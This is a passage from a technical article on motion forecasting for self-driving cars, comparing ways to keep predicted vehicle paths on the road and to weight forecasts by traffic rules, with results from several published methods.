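Suppose an oncoming car approaches a junction. The forecaster gives it a probability of 0.55 of going straight on, 0.40 of turning right and 0.05 of making an illegal left turn across the self-driving car's lane. The planner slows down because the probability of a conflicting path exceeds its threshold of 0.02. If a filter deletes the illegal turn, the other two probabilities are rescaled to 0.58 and 0.42. The forecast probability of a conflict is then zero and the planner keeps its speed, although the oncoming driver is as likely to make the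 illegal turn as before.

Braking is not always safer, because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision and a car that stops in the middle of a junction creates a new hazard. Deleting a forecast is sometimes right, because a predicted path that goes through a wall and across the car's lane makes the car brake unnecessarily.

One of Elluswamy's examples shows how a filter could do harm. A vehicle ahead of a Tesla lost control on a slippery road, spun and hit a barrier. The Tesla began to slow while the other vehicle was still moving away from the Tesla's path. The useful forecast is that the vehicle leaves its lane, hits the barrier and comes back across the road. A filter that keeps forecasts in their lanes would delete that forecast.

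A map can also add hazards for the planner to consider. In the method of Khandelwal and colleagues, which forecasts motion lane by lane, the planner can use the map to find lanes that conflict with its route and request forecasts along them. An illegal manoeuvre may not follow any mapped lane, so the method also lets engineers add one to the map or the software generate one.

### The case against written rules

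Urmson uses a motorway lane change to show how quickly written rules become inadequate. The decision is easy if the adjacent lane is empty or has a vehicle alongside. But no simple set of statements gives the right answer when the gap is small, a driver behind slows slightly and the exit is approaching.

Rules also conflict. Elluswamy describes a large puddle on a road with a clear view and no oncoming traffic. A rule would normally keep the car out of the oncoming lane, but briefly entering that lane is better than driving through the water. In a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy calls such choices "mini-trolley problems", and he thinks a network should learn them from human driving. An engineer could add an exception for puddles, then others for parked lorries and fallen branches. The example is a good argument against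 a hard ban on entering the oncoming lane, but a weaker one against a soft constraint or a hard ban that applies only when a vehicle is coming.

Modules with hand-written interfaces also lose information. For example, a list of each pedestrian's position and speed omits that one of them has turned their head towards the kerb. Elluswamy adds that the stages of driving are tightly coupled, so later stages have to account for errors in earlier ones, and that passing probabilities between modules does this badly in practice. These problems count against building the whole driver from such modules, but less against adding a checker, because the driver can still use the full learned information. Waymo's components pass each other learned representations as well as explicit objects and map elements, and the explicit ones are used partly to check trajectories.

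A fixed rule-based checker can hold back a planner that has become better than the rules. Suppose the planner makes one dangerous plan in 100,000, and the checker catches all of them but also wrongly rejects one plan in a million. Ten out of every eleven rejections are correct. If the planner improves until only one plan in ten million is dangerous, ten out of every eleven rejections are mistakes. The checker may still be worth having, because a missed danger is far worse than a needless stop, but it helps less than before. Kendall goes further and argues that combining a rules-based system with an end-to-end one often gets "the worst of both worlds" or adds cost and complexity.

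### What the companies say

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that "pure end-to-end systems" do not meet the company's safety standard at the scale its fleet drives. He adds that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that a car on the road has no refresh button. Waymo says it has tried the same tools, but neither the interview nor its own post gives the test results.

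Waymo uses "pure" to describe a network that turns raw pixels directly into steering commands. Its own system also learns end to end. The validation layer that Waymo calls a "hard backstop" is "AI-based" and uses learned techniques to enforce limits from physics and traffic law, so it is a poor example of a purely non-learned component. Waymo treats its high-definition maps as another input, like a sensor, and says they leave more computing power for whatever is new on the road.

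Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with a long head start in testing and data.

Tesla relies mainly on the learned driver. Elluswamy says the cross-checking copies, the network's extra outputs and tests in a learned simulator make it safe. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla's cars don't require detailed local maps, although Elluswamy lists maps and navigation data among the network's inputs. According to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026), Elon Musk's plan for autonomy depends on building millions of two-seat robotaxis. Surveying every city in detail would slow that plan down. By mid-2026, Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, compared with Waymo's 200 million, Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* reports.

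Wayve objects to written safety logic. Its vice president of AI, Vijay Badrinarayanan, told Shirouzu of Reuters that such logic "becomes brittle" in situations nobody predicted. Wayve also doesn't use high-definition maps. It wants to license one system to many carmakers, and separate maps and code for each city would slow that down. It still accepts a need for safety engineering. Kendall says more data alone won't remove the errors, so the architecture has to be "safe by design". Shirouzu reports that Wayve's driving engine maps the unfolding traffic situation and identifies safe paths. Nissan, a customer, calls the system the most advanced but says it is "difficult to peer into it and ...". Wayve's London rides with Uber are supervised (Wayve, 2026).

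Waabi fits less neatly with the other two. In an interview with the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International, it rejected both the traditional modular system and the "black box" alternative. Waabi's *Redefining safety* describes an end-to-end trained driver that the company calls "fully interpretable", with layers of redundancy and a switch to minimal-risk manoeuvres after a fault, but does not mention maps. Waabi's *A Scalable Approach to Safety* (2023) says the system will follow the rules of the road more strictly than human drivers typically do, but does not specify whether written rules or training will achieve this. Waabi promotes a single model for both lorries and robotaxis, so it too benefits if one learned system can replace many specialised ones.

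Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the differences are smaller than either side admits. Wayve's own diagram, for example, includes a "safety expert sub-system". Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Shirouzu that end-to-end models should be quicker to develop and deploy, but would not call either approach safer.

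## Keeping forecasts on the road

Engineers have three main ways to stop a forecaster from predicting that other vehicles will leave the road. They can penalise off-road candidate paths during training, describe the scene in coordinates that follow the lanes, or allow only paths that lie on the road. The methods differ most on roads unlike those in the training data.

### Penalties during training

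Rahimi and Alahi use their off-road score both as a measure and as a training penalty. The score is the total distance by which the $T$ positions of all $M$ candidates lie outside the drivable area, with a safety margin, divided by $M$. The software measures the distance from each position to every edge of the area and keeps the smallest. It also draws a ray from the position and counts the edges that the ray crosses. If the count is odd, the position is inside the area.

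Outside the drivable area, the slope of this penalty makes each training step push a stray position towards the nearest drivable ground. The push is equally strong at half a metre and at 15 metres from the area. The nearest drivable ground can be on the wrong road, because a candidate forecast that runs deep into a block of buildings may be closer to the next street than to the road it left.

The off-road loss covers all the candidates, whereas the usual winner-takes-all loss corrects only the one closest to the recorded path. In the earlier example, where one candidate drives straight on and five run into a shop, the usual loss would be the same if the five ended 70 metres from the true path instead of 17. If the drivable area ends 3 metres to the side of the car's path, each of the five is 2 metres outside it after two seconds and 14 metres outside after three. With no margin, the off-road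 loss is 5 × 16 / 6, or about 13, and training corrects all five.

A candidate can stay on the road and still face the wrong way. The direction loss takes the position $y^i_t$ of candidate $i$ at time $t$, with heading $\gamma^i_t$, and compares it to the points $c$ on the lane centrelines, each with its own direction $\theta_c$:

$$\delta(c,y^i_t)=\max\big(\lVert c-y^i_t\rVert-m_d,\ 0\big)+\max\big(|\theta_c-\gamma^i_t|-m_\theta,\ 0\big)$$

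$$L_{\text{dir}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{c}\ \delta(c,y^i_t)$$

The margins $m_d$ and $m_\theta$ allow small differences in position and angle. Taking the minimum over all centreline points helps at junctions, where a car halfway through a left turn may be nearest to a lane that goes straight on. The turning lane, perhaps a metre further away, has the right direction and gives the smaller $\delta$. According to Rahimi and Alahi, an earlier heading penalty used only the nearest centreline and had to exclude junctions.

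This loss adds a distance in metres to an angle, so its value depends on the angle's unit. If the angle is in radians and both margins are zero, a forecast that follows the middle of an oncoming lane in the wrong direction scores about 3.1 per position. A forecast that points the right way but runs 3.1 metres from the nearest centreline scores the same.

A network could satisfy both penalties by putting every candidate in the same lane. Rahimi and Alahi therefore add a term that rewards spread, measured as the sum of the average distances between every pair of candidates that stay on the road. They exclude off-road candidates because a network could otherwise increase the reward by scattering candidates off the road. Training with this term from the start was unstable, so they added it only for the final ten passes through the data.

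The training objective is the forecaster's original loss plus a weighted sum of the penalties. The table gives the off-road score (lower is better) for two forecasters, with six candidates over six seconds.

| Forecaster and dataset | Original scenes: no penalty | Off-road penalty | All three terms | Altered scenes: no penalty | Off-road penalty | All three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 1.58 | 1.67 | 8.89 | 7.41 | 6.93 |
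| AutoBots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 1.09 | 1.01 | 4.69 | 3.34 | 3.09 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 4.16 | 1.69 | 3.53 |
| AutoBots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 1.19 | 1.01 | 0.80 |

Rahimi and Alahi report average reductions of 47 per cent on original scenes and 37 per cent on altered ones. These figures match, to within a point, the averages from picking the better of two versions in each row. The version with only the off-road penalty cuts the score by an average of 44 per cent on original scenes and 30 per cent on altered ones, and the version with all three terms cuts it by 40 and 26 per cent.

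The penalties did little harm to accuracy. With the off-road penalty, Wayformer's average error on Argoverse 2 stayed at 0.87 metres, and AutoBots' fell from 0.92 to 0.86. With all three terms, AutoBots got slightly worse, at 0.95. The direction penalty kept forecasts on the road about as well as the off-road penalty did. On nuScenes, using the direction penalty by itself lowered Wayformer's off-road score to 1.56.

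An off-road penalty doesn't guarantee that forecasts stay on the road, because training minimises a weighted sum in which a closer match to the recorded path can outweigh a small off-road distance. Rahimi and Alahi chose weights that left accuracy near its original level, which also limits the penalty's effect. On a new road, the forecaster relies only on what it learned from the roads in its training data. Even with the penalty, scores on altered scenes were three to six times those on the original scenes. This ratio was about the same as without the penalty for Wayformer on Argoverse 2, and higher in the other three comparisons.

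These losses also treat a vehicle as a point, so with no margin a car can incur no penalty even when nearly half of it is over the road edge. A larger margin fixes this on a straight road, but in a turn the car's corners sweep outside the path of its centre. *FeaXDrive* (2026) and *SV-WAM* (2026), two methods for the self-driving car's own path, calculate the distance at points around the vehicle's whole outline.

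### Penalising the finished forecast

Some newer forecasters use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a set of paths remains. Liang, Naderiparizi and colleagues (2026), in *Integration Matters*, argue that the usual training penalty for off-road paths misses most of these forecasters' mistakes. During training, the network learns to recover recorded paths from copies with noise added. Recorded paths are on the road, so the recovered ones mostly are too, and the penalty is close to zero. When the network generates a forecast from pure noise, it produces intermediate paths that rarely occurred in training, and some of these are off the road.

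Their method runs the whole generation process during training, measures how far the finished paths leave the road, and sends the correction back through every step. Training keeps the weights of an existing trained forecaster fixed and adjusts only small added components. They tested the method on a merging site from the INTERACTION dataset, with one second of history and a three-second forecast. The off-road rate here is the share of forecast trajectories that break the drivable-area constraint.

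| Method | Off-road rate | Average error, best of six | Spread of the six endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion forecaster | 9.03% | 0.20 m | 2.75 m |
| Penalty on recovered paths | 8.52% | 0.18 m | 2.67 m |
| Correction only while generating | 3.78% | 0.19 m | 1.92 m |
| Penalty on finished paths | 0.30% | 0.18 m | 1.91 m |

The second row supports their explanation, since a penalty applied in the usual place changed very little. Correcting the paths only during generation did more, but it can distort them. In an example from *Improved Constrained Generation by Bridging Pretrained Generative Models* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, this kind of correction pushed one off-road vehicle to the opposite boundary and bent the path of another that needed no correction.

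The spread of the six candidates fell by about 30 per cent. Part of this drop may be harmless, because off-road candidates add to the spread, but the figures do not show how much useful variety was lost. The method still computes the direction back to the road while it generates a forecast, so it is partly a run-time correction. Liang and colleagues prove that the corrected forecasts settle inside the permitted region as the noise shrinks to zero, but a real forecaster stops after a fixed number of steps, and 3 paths in 1,000 still left the road. The main results come from a single site, although the team also ran the method at other locations.

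### Coordinates that follow the lane

Path planners have long used lane coordinates, also called Frenet coordinates. *Path Diffuser* (2025) defines them as the distance $s$ along a reference centreline and the offset $d$ from it. Bends disappear in these coordinates, so a car that keeps to the middle of its lane has $d=0$ even on a winding road.

Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Track*, built a wrapper that puts an existing forecaster into these coordinates. It works in five steps:

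1. Find the lanes. The software assigns the vehicle to the closest lane whose direction is within 45 degrees of its heading, and follows that lane until it has 110 metres of centreline. Where the lane forks, it copies the centreline and follows each branch.

2. Convert the scene. For each centreline, the software rewrites the map and the histories of all road users as distances and offsets, with the vehicle at $s=0$. It replaces the direction of each map point with the curvature there, so the network still has a record of how sharply the road bends.

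3. Run the forecaster once for each centreline. With $N$ centrelines and six candidates for each, this gives $6N$ candidates.

4. Convert the candidates back to ordinary map positions.

5. Merge them. A small trained network estimates how probable each centreline is from the vehicle's past path. Multiplying this by the forecaster's own probabilities gives a figure for every candidate. The software keeps the most probable candidate, deletes any other that ends within one metre of it, and repeats until it has six.

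Hallgarten and colleagues kept each forecasting network's architecture but retrained its weights on recorded paths, after converting each path to the centreline it followed most closely.

The bend example shows what the conversion does. The car travels at 10 metres per second, and a bend with a radius of 30 metres begins 5 metres ahead. In lane coordinates, its history is a straight line with $d=0$ and $s$ rising by 10 metres every second. A forecaster that simply extends this line predicts $s=30$, $d=0$ after three seconds. Converted back, this is 5 metres of straight road and then 25 metres round the bend, which turns the car through 25/30 radians, or about 48 degrees. The car is now

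$$5+30\sin(0.83)\approx 27.2\ \text{metres ahead},\qquad 30\,(1-\cos(0.83))\approx 9.8\ \text{metres to the side},$$

in the middle of its lane. Extending the history in ordinary coordinates puts it 30 metres straight ahead, about 10 metres away from there. In lane coordinates, that straight-on forecast becomes $s=25.8$, $d=9.1$. To repeat the old mistake, the network would have to predict a swerve of 9 metres.

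Hallgarten and colleagues tested two networks on the first Argoverse dataset and on altered versions of its scenes. Their off-road probability is the total probability that the forecaster assigns to candidates with at least one position off the road. They bent each road left and right and reported the worse result. They also wrapped a simple untrained forecaster, which assumes the vehicle holds one of six accelerations.

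| Forecaster | Original scenes: average error, best candidate | Original scenes: off-road | Single turn: off-road | S-bend: off-road | Ripple: off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.772 m | 1.7% | 65.5% | 67.1% | 72.9% |
| MultiPath++, wrapped | 0.837 m | 1.2% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| LaneGCN | 0.645 m | 0.7% | 38.2% | 63.9% | 61.2% |
| LaneGCN, wrapped | 0.737 m | 1.1% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
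| Constant acceleration | 2.659 m | 14.5% | 58.2% | 57.6% | 61.9% |
| Constant acceleration, wrapped | 2.410 m | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

The last two rows show that most of the gain comes from the coordinates. Even the constant-acceleration rule, which learns nothing about roads, produced forecasts that stopped leaving the road. Its average error on original scenes is about three times that of the wrapped networks, so the networks do more than follow lanes.

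One possible reason the networks fail in ordinary coordinates is that they extend the past motion and neglect the map, as Bahari and colleagues suspected. A network given no past motion should then have to rely on the map. But when Hallgarten and colleagues removed the history from LaneGCN's input, its off-road probability on S-bends rose from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent. Hiding the history in half of the training examples instead gave 59.6 per cent. So extending the past can't be the whole explanation. The networks may also have learned which path shapes are common and fall back on those.

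On ordinary roads, the wrapper raised the average error by 8 per cent for MultiPath++ and 14 per cent for LaneGCN. Part of this increase comes from the merging step, where the software has to guess which lane the driver will choose before cutting the list to six candidates. When given the right lane in advance, wrapped MultiPath++ had an average error of 0.808 metres instead of 0.837, and wrapped LaneGCN 0.716 instead of 0.737. Most of the increase therefore remains even with a perfect lane choice. A planner that can use more than six candidates avoids some of the increase, since wrapped MultiPath++ was slightly more accurate than the original when all $6N$ were kept.

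Most of the remaining off-road forecasts come from the first step. If a vehicle has just passed the point where a turning lane splits off, the software may assign it to the straight lane and never list the turn. In one example, the wrapped network still predicted the right turn, as a large offset from the straight centreline. This flexibility is useful, but such forecasts sometimes go slightly over the road edge, and they account for the small rise in LaneGCN's off-road probability on original scenes.

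The wrapper makes lane-following easy but doesn't enforce it, because the network can still output any value of $d$. It also doesn't restrict speed. If the bend had a radius of 10 metres, a car could take it at no more than about 8 metres per second, but extending the history would still send the car round it at 10. A forecast can also stay on the road and still be inaccurate. On altered scenes, the wrapped LaneGCN's most probable candidate ended more than two metres from the reference path 70 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent on original scenes. Some of that error is probably artificial, because nobody drove the reference paths in the altered scenes. Hallgarten and colleagues made them by bending the recorded paths along with the road and slowing them where necessary.

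The inside of a bend also causes a geometrical problem. A pedestrian standing at the centre of a 30-metre bend is equally far from every point on it, so no single value of $s$ is right. Hallgarten and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is ambiguous in some cases.

The wrapper also relies on the map more than the original forecaster did. *Uncertainty Matters* (2026) points out that forecasters usually treat the map as exact, so if the mapping software detects a turn that does not exist, they can confidently forecast a car taking it. If the bend in the example existed only on the map, the wrapper would cause the 10-metre error that it otherwise prevents.

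### Choosing from a fixed list of paths

A forecaster can also choose its output from a list of ready-made paths, as the 2019 network CoverNet does. In *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge*, Boulton, Grigore and Wolff (2020) explain how to build the list. The software takes a large sample of recorded paths and selects enough of them that every path in the sample lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a selected one. The network then assigns a probability to each path on the list.

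The list grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For three-second forecasts on Argoverse, it has 682 paths at $\varepsilon$ = 3 metres, 1,571 at 2 metres and 5,077 at 1 metre. For six-second forecasts on nuScenes, it has 9,909 paths at 1 metre.

With a fixed list, every output is a path that some real vehicle drove, apart from tracking errors in the recordings. A match within $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed only for paths in the sample, so a new kind of bend may have no good match. The list also contains no information about the road ahead, so it can include a right turn recorded at a junction even when the vehicle is on a street without one, where that path would run into a wall.

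Finer lists don't necessarily give better forecasts. With CoverNet on Argoverse, the average error of the best of five candidates was 1.00 metre at $\varepsilon=2$ and 1.05 metres with the finer list at $\varepsilon=1$. Boulton and colleagues found that networks with very long lists tend to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training examples. MultiPath, which adjusts the path it chooses from the list, reached 0.94 metres with the 2-metre list. But an adjusted path is no longer one that a vehicle drove, so the guarantee is lost.

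To bring in the road, Boulton and colleagues added a penalty that suits a list. For each path $k$, a label $r_k$ is 1 if the whole path lies in the drivable area and 0 if it doesn't. With $\sigma$ squashing the network's raw score $x_k$ into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty is

$$\Omega=-\sum_{k}\Big[r_k\log\sigma(x_k)+(1-r_k)\log\big(1-\sigma(x_k)\big)\Big].$$

The labels come from the map alone, so engineers can pretrain the network at any number of map positions without recording traffic. Pretraining helped considerably when traffic recordings were scarce. With the full dataset, it slightly but consistently improved compliance with the drivable area, with larger gains for less probable candidate trajectories, which the ordinary training objective corrects least. The penalty is a soft constraint, so the network can still predict off-road trajectories.

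### Deleting paths that leave the road

*KI-PMF* (Vivekanandan, Abouelazm and colleagues, 2023) replaces the penalty with a filter. It starts with 2,800 paths that satisfy limits on how a vehicle can move. For each scene, it draws polygons around the nearby lanes, using the mapped centrelines and lane widths, and deletes any path with a point outside them. This takes less than half a millisecond on an ordinary processor. A network then scores the remaining paths, using the lanes the vehicle could reach and the motion of other road users.

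The filter acts as a hard constraint: it deletes off-road paths from the list, so the network can't choose them. This guarantees only that the predicted centre of the vehicle is on the road at the sampled times, and only if the mapped centrelines and widths are right. It doesn't rule out collisions, because the filter ignores other traffic.

Vivekanandan and colleagues report that their method scores 0.99 on Argoverse for drivable-area compliance, the share of candidates that stay within the road boundary. A simple nearest-neighbour forecaster scores 0.87, or 0.94 with similar map pruning. They don't explain why their method falls short of 1. One possible cause is that the polygons around the lanes differ from the drivable area that the benchmark uses.

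The filter deletes about 48 per cent of the paths, leaving roughly 1,450 to cover everything the driver might do. Even a perfect choice from the original list would have an average error of 0.92 metres, while LaneGCN, the network on which the method is built, already achieves 0.90 with its best of six forecasts. Further training could not close that gap without a better list. With a list built differently, the best-of-six error was 1.12 metres, still worse than LaneGCN's, but only 21 per cent of forecasts missed altogether, compared with 26 per cent for LaneGCN. The most probable forecast was also more accurate, with a final error of 3.41 metres against LaneGCN's 3.78.

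The method was not tested on altered roads. The filter would reject the forecast that continues straight at a sharp bend, but few paths on the list may fit an unusual road. If none fits, the software needs another source of forecasts.

A more recent method learns which paths to drop. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, train a network to compress recorded driving into 64 typical paths. A second network, the selector, ranks these for the scene at hand, and only the top 16 go on to the final stage. To train the selector, the software finds the lanes that the vehicle could reach and gives each typical path a target probability that falls with the distance $d_k$ from its endpoint to the nearest of those lanes:

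$$P_{\text{lane}}(k)=\frac{e^{-\alpha d_k}}{\sum_j e^{-\alpha d_j}}$$

The target depends only on where a path ends, so a path that cuts across a corner and finishes in a lane gets a high target. The method does not guarantee an on-road forecast, because the selector is a trained network and the final stage can move the paths that the selector passes on.

Han and colleagues compared it with other forecasters on ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, using six candidate forecasts per vehicle. Their stricter measure also includes traffic-rule constraints, such as whether the lanes connect.

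| Forecaster | Stays in the drivable area | Also passes the stricter check | Final error, best of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (the base model) | 0.925 | 0.665 | 1.67 m |
| Wayformer | 0.905 | 0.691 | 1.66 m |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.937 | 0.692 | 1.49 m |
| AutoBots | 0.937 | 0.699 | 1.72 m |
| LAMP | 0.942 | 0.774 | 1.79 m |

In the first column, between 6 and 10 per cent of the standard forecasters' candidates leave the road when all six per scene are counted over six seconds. Bahari and colleagues measured near-zero off-road rates on original scenes, but they scored one candidate per scene over three seconds. The higher rates are consistent with training, which corrects the less probable candidates least. About 3 in 10 candidates fail the stricter check, although some of those may be illegal moves that a driver could make.

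LAMP's gain over its base model is small in the first column and larger in the second, and its final error is 7 per cent higher. The selector does contribute. When Han and colleagues passed all 64 typical paths to the final stage, the share in the drivable area fell to 0.898, and when they cut the number to six, it fell to 0.875. Adapting the typical paths to the map raised the share to 0.983, but the candidates bunched around ordinary lane-following, and the average distance between their endpoints fell by more than a third. Han and colleagues therefore left this change out of the final model.

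### Building paths between the lane boundaries

Abouelazm and colleagues avoid the gaps in a fixed list by building new paths for each scene. Their software finds the lanes the vehicle may be in, traces every lane it can legally reach from there, and groups these lanes by direction, such as straight on or right. For each direction, it extracts the leftmost and rightmost edges of the road as a pair of lines up to 150 metres long, with a point every metre. Each vehicle has at most six pairs.

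For each pair of points, $l_j$ on the left edge and $r_j$ on the right, the network outputs a weight $w_j$ between 0 and 1. The forecast path goes through

$$p_j=w_j\,l_j+(1-w_j)\,r_j .$$

Every such point lies on the straight line between the two edges. In the bend example, the edges curve with the road, so the path follows the bend whatever weights the network picks. This guarantee also applies only to the centre of the vehicle, so a bad choice of weights can put the vehicle on the edge of its lane, with half of it sticking out. One pair of edges can span several lanes, which leaves room for lane changes.

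The network also predicts an acceleration for each time step, which the software limits to 8 metres per second squared in either direction. A steering rule then moves a simulated vehicle along the path by aiming at a point 10 metres ahead, with a minimum turning radius of about 3.3 metres. The forecast is this vehicle's track. The guarantee strictly applies only to the path, because a vehicle that aims 10 metres ahead starts turning before it reaches a bend. Because the limits on acceleration and turning apply separately, they would still allow a 3.3-metre turn at 10 metres per second, which needs more than four times the tyre grip that Bahari and colleagues assume.

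Abouelazm and colleagues added this to the forecaster HPTR and compared the two versions on their altered scenes. The share of trajectories with at least one off-road position fell from 66 to 1 per cent, and the share of off-road positions fell from 26 to 0.3 per cent. They attribute the remaining off-road cases to small errors from smoothing the edges. On unaltered scenes, the share of trajectories that left the road fell from 1.5 to 0.2 per cent.

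On ordinary scenes, HPTR's average error rose from 0.88 to 0.95 metres and its miss rate from 26 to 30 per cent. The physical limits appear to cause this more than the road edges do, since a version of HPTR with a physical motion model but no edges had a higher average error, 1.10 metres. The recordings are noisy, and 29 per cent of the recorded paths break the physical limits at some point, so a forecaster that stays within those limits can't match the data exactly. Even a simulated vehicle that follows the recorded path as closely as possible has an average error of 0.21 metres, so part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from failing to reproduce tracking noise.

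The method cut the final error of the best of six forecasts from 20.2 to 3.8 metres on left U-turns, which the training data lacks. Every case still counts as a miss, but the planner now gets a forecast of a vehicle turning round.

The guarantee depends on the software finding the right edges. In 0.28 per cent of Argoverse 2 scenes it found none, because the drivable area had gaps or the map lacked lanes. Abouelazm and colleagues attribute these failures to the dataset, but a car on the road will also meet faulty maps and will need some other forecast when it does. They leave pedestrians and cyclists to future work, since neither keeps to the road as cars do. Because the edges follow only permitted directions, the network cannot forecast a driver turning the wrong way into a one-way street.

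## Weighting forecasts by traffic rules and signals

A road edge stays in one place, so software can compare a forecast with it one position at a time. Most traffic rules can't be checked by position alone. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) identifies both spatial and temporal aspects in each traffic rule. A path across a stop line can be illegal now and legal three seconds later. A bus may use a lane that is closed to cars, and whether a driver may pull out of a side road depends on approaching traffic. The wording of the law is also often vague. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) gives the example of "safe distance", which drivers interpret differently.

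### A red light as a formula

Let $q_t$ be the distance of a vehicle's front bumper past the stop line at step $t$, negative before the line. Let $\mathrm{red}_t$ be true if the signal for that vehicle's lane and turn is red. The rule is then

$$G\big(q_t\le 0\ \wedge\ q_{t+1}>0\ \Rightarrow\ \neg\,\mathrm{red}_{t+1}\big).$$

In temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, the operator $G$ means "at every step". The other symbols mean "and", "implies" and "not". A trajectory satisfies the formula if the vehicle never moves from behind the line to beyond it while its light is red. A vehicle that has already crossed the line when the light turns red does not violate the formula.

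To check whether a forecast has a vehicle crossing the stop line on red, the software needs the line's position and the vehicle's length, because forecasts usually give only the vehicle's centre. It must also identify which signal applies, since a left-turn arrow can be red while traffic going straight on has green.

The software also has to forecast the signal's colour at each future step, which is the hardest input to obtain. Suppose a car is 30 metres from the line, travelling at 10 metres per second towards a red light. A candidate forecast in which the car keeps this speed has it crossing the line after three seconds. If the light turns green after two seconds, that crossing is legal and the forecast may well be right, but software that assumes the light will stay red counts it as a violation.

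Exceptions to traffic rules require more inputs. For example, a driver must stop before turning right on red, so the software has to check whether the car stopped at an earlier time step.

Research data often lacks these inputs. Besides signals, Argoverse 2 also lacks road signs, as *CAMNet* (2025) points out.

### From written rules to a compliance score

*Driving, Fast or Slow* (Kohaut, Divo and colleagues, 2026) presents the most developed attempt to apply written traffic rules to an existing forecaster. Its wrapper, Trajectory Compliance-Shaping (TraCS), changes the probabilities of the six candidate trajectories but not their shapes.

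An engineer writes a rule in ordinary English. A language model, the coder, translates it into a short program in Resin, a logic language that handles probabilities. A compiler checks that the program is well formed, and a second language model, the judge, checks that it matches the English. If either check fails, the coder revises the program using the feedback. The process takes about 21 seconds on average, and the same program then works for every scene.

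The coder can use only a fixed vocabulary, which includes lanes, lane markings, crossings, junctions, other road users, and the speed, acceleration and type of the road user in question. The judge has instructions to accept a reasonable approximation when this vocabulary can't express a rule exactly.

Kohaut and colleagues tested the process on seven rules. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote accepted programs for all seven on the first attempt. Qwen3 27B, a smaller model, did so for two at first and six after revisions. With Gemma 4 31B, the loop accepted all seven programs, but only six were correct, so a program can be wrong even if the compiler and the judge approve it.

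The seven rules include these:

- Pedestrians move no faster than 5 km/h and enter the road only within 5 metres of a crossing.
- Cyclists keep to 25 km/h and use a bike lane if one is within 5 metres, except at junctions.
- Buses turn and accelerate gently, and use nearby bus lanes.
- Vehicles stay more than 5 metres from other vehicles.

None of the seven covers signals, stop signs or stop lines, and the vocabulary has no terms for them. The published version of TraCS therefore applies traffic rules but does not account for traffic control.

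Some of the rules also describe normal traffic poorly. Two cars side by side in the middle of 3.6-metre lanes are less than 5 metres apart. Many people walk at about 5 km/h, so a brisk walker breaks the pedestrian rule.

The software next calculates the probability that each forecast position obeys the rules. Because the map is uncertain, the software shifts the map features at random many times to estimate, for example, the probability that a cyclist is in the bike lane. Suppose this probability is 0.6 and the probability that the cyclist is at a junction is 0.5. Either one satisfies the bike-lane rule, so the software adds the probabilities of both (0.3), only the bike lane (0.3) and only the junction (0.2) to get 0.8.

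Let $P_{k,n}$ be this probability for position $n$ of candidate $k$. The candidate's compliance score $s_k$ is the geometric mean over its $N$ positions, rescaled so that the six scores add up to one:

$$s_k\propto\exp\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log P_{k,n}\Big).$$

Kohaut and colleagues chose the geometric mean because one severe violation lowers it disproportionately. Over a long forecast, the effect is modest. If 59 of 60 positions have a probability of 0.9 and one has 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.80 and the ordinary average is 0.885, compared with 0.90 on either measure for a candidate with no violation. Crossing a stop line on red takes a single step, so even with signals in the vocabulary, this score would only mildly penalise running a red light.

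### Multiplying the score into the forecast

TraCS combines the forecaster's probability $p_k$ with the compliance score, using a weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$p_k^{\text{fused}}\propto p_k\,(6s_k)^{w}.$$

With $w=0$ the rules have no effect. With $w=1$ the software multiplies the two numbers and rescales the results to add up to one. (The factor of 6 is the same for every candidate and disappears in the rescaling.)

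| Candidate | Forecaster's probability | Compliance score | Product | Fused probability, $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0200 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.0875 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0375 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0200 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.0060 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.0020 | 0.01 |

The forecaster's original top prediction is now about a quarter as probable as the new top prediction. If all six compliance scores were equal, each would be 1/6, so every factor $(6s_k)^w$ would be 1 and the forecast would not change.

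Kohaut and colleagues argue that this weighting preserves forecasts of people who break the rules on purpose. If every candidate trajectory for such a driver violates the rules, the scores are all similarly low, and the forecaster's own probabilities stay about the same. The arithmetic is right, but the condition is seldom met, because a good forecaster also includes some legal trajectories for a driver who might break the law.

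In the earlier junction example, the forecaster gave an oncoming car's illegal left turn a probability of 0.05. Suppose that turn has a mean compliance of 0.1 and the two legal paths each have 0.9. With $w=1$, the turn's probability falls to about 0.006, below the planner's 0.02 threshold for slowing down.

The claim can fail even when all the candidates are illegal, because the rescaling keeps only the ratios between scores. A candidate with a mean compliance of 0.002 is weighted down tenfold relative to one with 0.02, just as a candidate with 0.09 is relative to one with 0.9.

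### The trained gate

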